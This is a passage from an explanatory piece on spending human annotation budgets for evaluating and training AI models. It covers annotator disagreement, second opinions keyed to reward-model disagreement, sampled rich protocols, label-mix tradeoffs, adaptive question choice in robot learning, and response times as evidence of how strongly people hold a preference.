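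The formula leaves out differences between annotators, and adding items doesn't average them out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that differences between systems look less statistically significant once the analysis accounts for variation between annotators, so studies need larger budgets. A developer can reduce the problem by spreading the same number of judgments over more people.

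The advice changes when the developer cares about disagreement among annotators. If 60 percent of people find a joke offensive, a model that predicts 60 percent is better than one that predicts 95, but scoring against the majority vote rates them equally. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated such evaluations using distributions fitted to five sets of human labels, most of them on toxic or offensive language, safety and jobs. For every set, at least one measure reliably distinguished two models with 1,000 judgments or fewer, and the smallest budget that was enough almost always had more than ten judgments per item. Measures that compare the full spread of answers gained most from extra judgments per item. But each simulated model also gave as many answers per item as the people did, so part of the gain may have come from measuring the models' behavior more precisely.

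Second opinions are also useful on selected pairs. Suppose a reward model is right 84 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the annotators'. If it disagrees with the first annotator, either answer is equally likely to be correct, and a second opinion yields the full 0.37 bits. If it agrees, a second opinion yields only 0.05 bits. A developer should therefore seek second opinions mainly on pairs where the annotator and the reward model disagree.

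### A rich protocol on a sample

A developer can also use a simple protocol for every answer and a rich one for a random sample. Suppose the developer wants to estimate a model's average score under careful marking. Rating an answer takes 1.5 minutes, and marking its errors afterwards takes another 4.5. The developer can compare the marked sample's ratings with those of the other answers and correct the estimate if the sample happens to be better or worse.

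How well this works depends on the correlation ρ between the quick ratings and the careful scores. If both vary in the usual way around a straight line, the best share of answers to mark is

√((1 − ρ²)/ρ² × 1.5/4.5)

| Correlation | Share of answers to mark | Hours saved, compared with marking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 15% |
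| 0.9 | 28% | 32% |

The saving is small unless the correlation is high, and for single texts it often won't be. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, ESA annotators' scores correlated at only 0.40 with the scores they had given two months earlier. A mixed design makes more sense when the developer has two purposes, such as ranking models on all the answers and learning from a sample what kinds of errors they make. The sample has to be random to show how common each error is. Marking only the answers that annotators rejected finds more errors per hour but makes the model look worse than it is.

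For training, the best mix of labels can depend on the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels priced at $1 with less accurate ones at 10 cents, on five sets of yes-or-no questions. Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, and buying only accurate ones worked best with more than $1,024. Between $256 and $1,024, a mixture did best, with training on the cheap labels first. If an accurate label took six minutes, 100 hours would produce 1,000 of them, equivalent to a $1,000 budget and near the top of the range where mixing helped. These thresholds are specific to those tasks and prices, and a rich label isn't always more accurate.

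When a project uses both kinds of feedback, it usually makes sense to collect the rich kind first. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that a robot learns at least as much from demonstrations followed by comparisons as from the reverse order, provided the comparisons are chosen for their expected information. This is because the robot can adapt its comparisons to what the demonstrations showed, while a request for a demonstration is the same whatever the robot already knows. By analogy, a developer could start with written critiques to learn what annotators care about, then choose pairs that differ in those qualities for them to compare.

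### Letting the learner pick the protocol

A system can choose the type of question each time instead of following an order fixed in advance. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a yes or no. Before each question, it estimates the expected information from the best question of each type and asks the one with the highest estimate.

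In three of the four simulated tasks, the system asked for one demonstration and then for comparisons, though in one of these tasks it occasionally asked for another demonstration. In the fourth, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then for comparisons. Averaged over the tasks, it learned more accurately than systems limited to one type of question and than a system that always began with three demonstrations. Its lead was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, where a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first.

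Fitzgerald and colleagues also assigned each question type a cost: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no question. When the system took these costs into account, it asked more yes-or-no questions and, on average, had the best ratio of learning to cost.

These results are encouraging, but they don't measure human time, because the time for each kind of feedback was assumed and the teacher was software that always gave the best answer it could find. The system also divided information by the logarithm of the time. A demonstration that took four times as long as a yes or no therefore had to provide only 1.9 times as much information to be chosen. That factor depends on the unit, and would fall to 1.2 if the same times were converted from minutes to seconds. A developer with a fixed number of hours should divide information by the time itself.

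Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a question's cost from the information it yields, and they prove that the robot should stop asking when the cost is greater than the value of the information for even the best remaining question. To use this rule, the developer first has to decide how many minutes a bit is worth. One baseline in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) also needs a scale factor to compare cost with information. Dividing information by time avoids this choice as long as the hours are already paid for.

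### Response times as free information

The software can record how long each choice takes without using any annotator time. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses these times to infer how strongly people prefer an answer. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option by a set amount. The evidence reaches that amount faster when the preference is strong, so the choice is quicker. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

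This matters when annotators have different preferences. Suppose 70 percent slightly prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer answer B four times as strongly. People would be better off on average with B, but with a suitable boundary, A wins 52 percent of the votes because each vote counts equally, however strong the preference behind it. Under the model, people with a slight preference take almost twice as long to decide, so decision times provide information about strength of preference that the vote totals leave out.

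Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate by weighting quick votes heavily and very slow ones close to zero. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true average preference as votes accumulate, even if every annotator is anonymous and votes only once. No amount of data on choices alone can guarantee this.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They estimated the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately, expressed as a direction representing the relative weight of money and delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate was off by about 6.5 degrees using choices alone and about 3.6 degrees using response times as well. The gain is modest, and the task is far simpler than comparing two answers from a language model. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, so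 nobody has shown that the method improves a reward model for text.

Reading time is the main obstacle to using response times. People choosing between two sums of money spend most of their time deciding, but an annotator comparing two long answers may read for five minutes and decide in five seconds. Small differences in reading speed can therefore hide the information in the decision time. Echenique and colleagues show how to correct for a fixed reading time and suggest including answer length in the model. A developer could also ask annotators to click when they finish reading and time only what follows, though some will have decided by then.

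The method also assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before they choose. If they don't, its estimate of the boundary drifts toward that of the least cautious person in the group. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each task type or group of annotators. The link between speed and certainty may not hold in annotation at all, since the students who labeled Setswana tweets spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on the others.

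If the model does hold, an annotator who is equally likely to choose either answer takes roughly 37 percent longer to decide, on average, than one who would choose the same answer nine times in ten. The closer pair carries 2.8 times as much Fisher information about the gap, so it still yields about twice as much per minute of deciding. This assumes that annotators keep weighing the answers until they reach a decision. If an annotator gives up on a hard pair and guesses, the guess adds no information, yet it gets more weight than a careful choice because it was quick.
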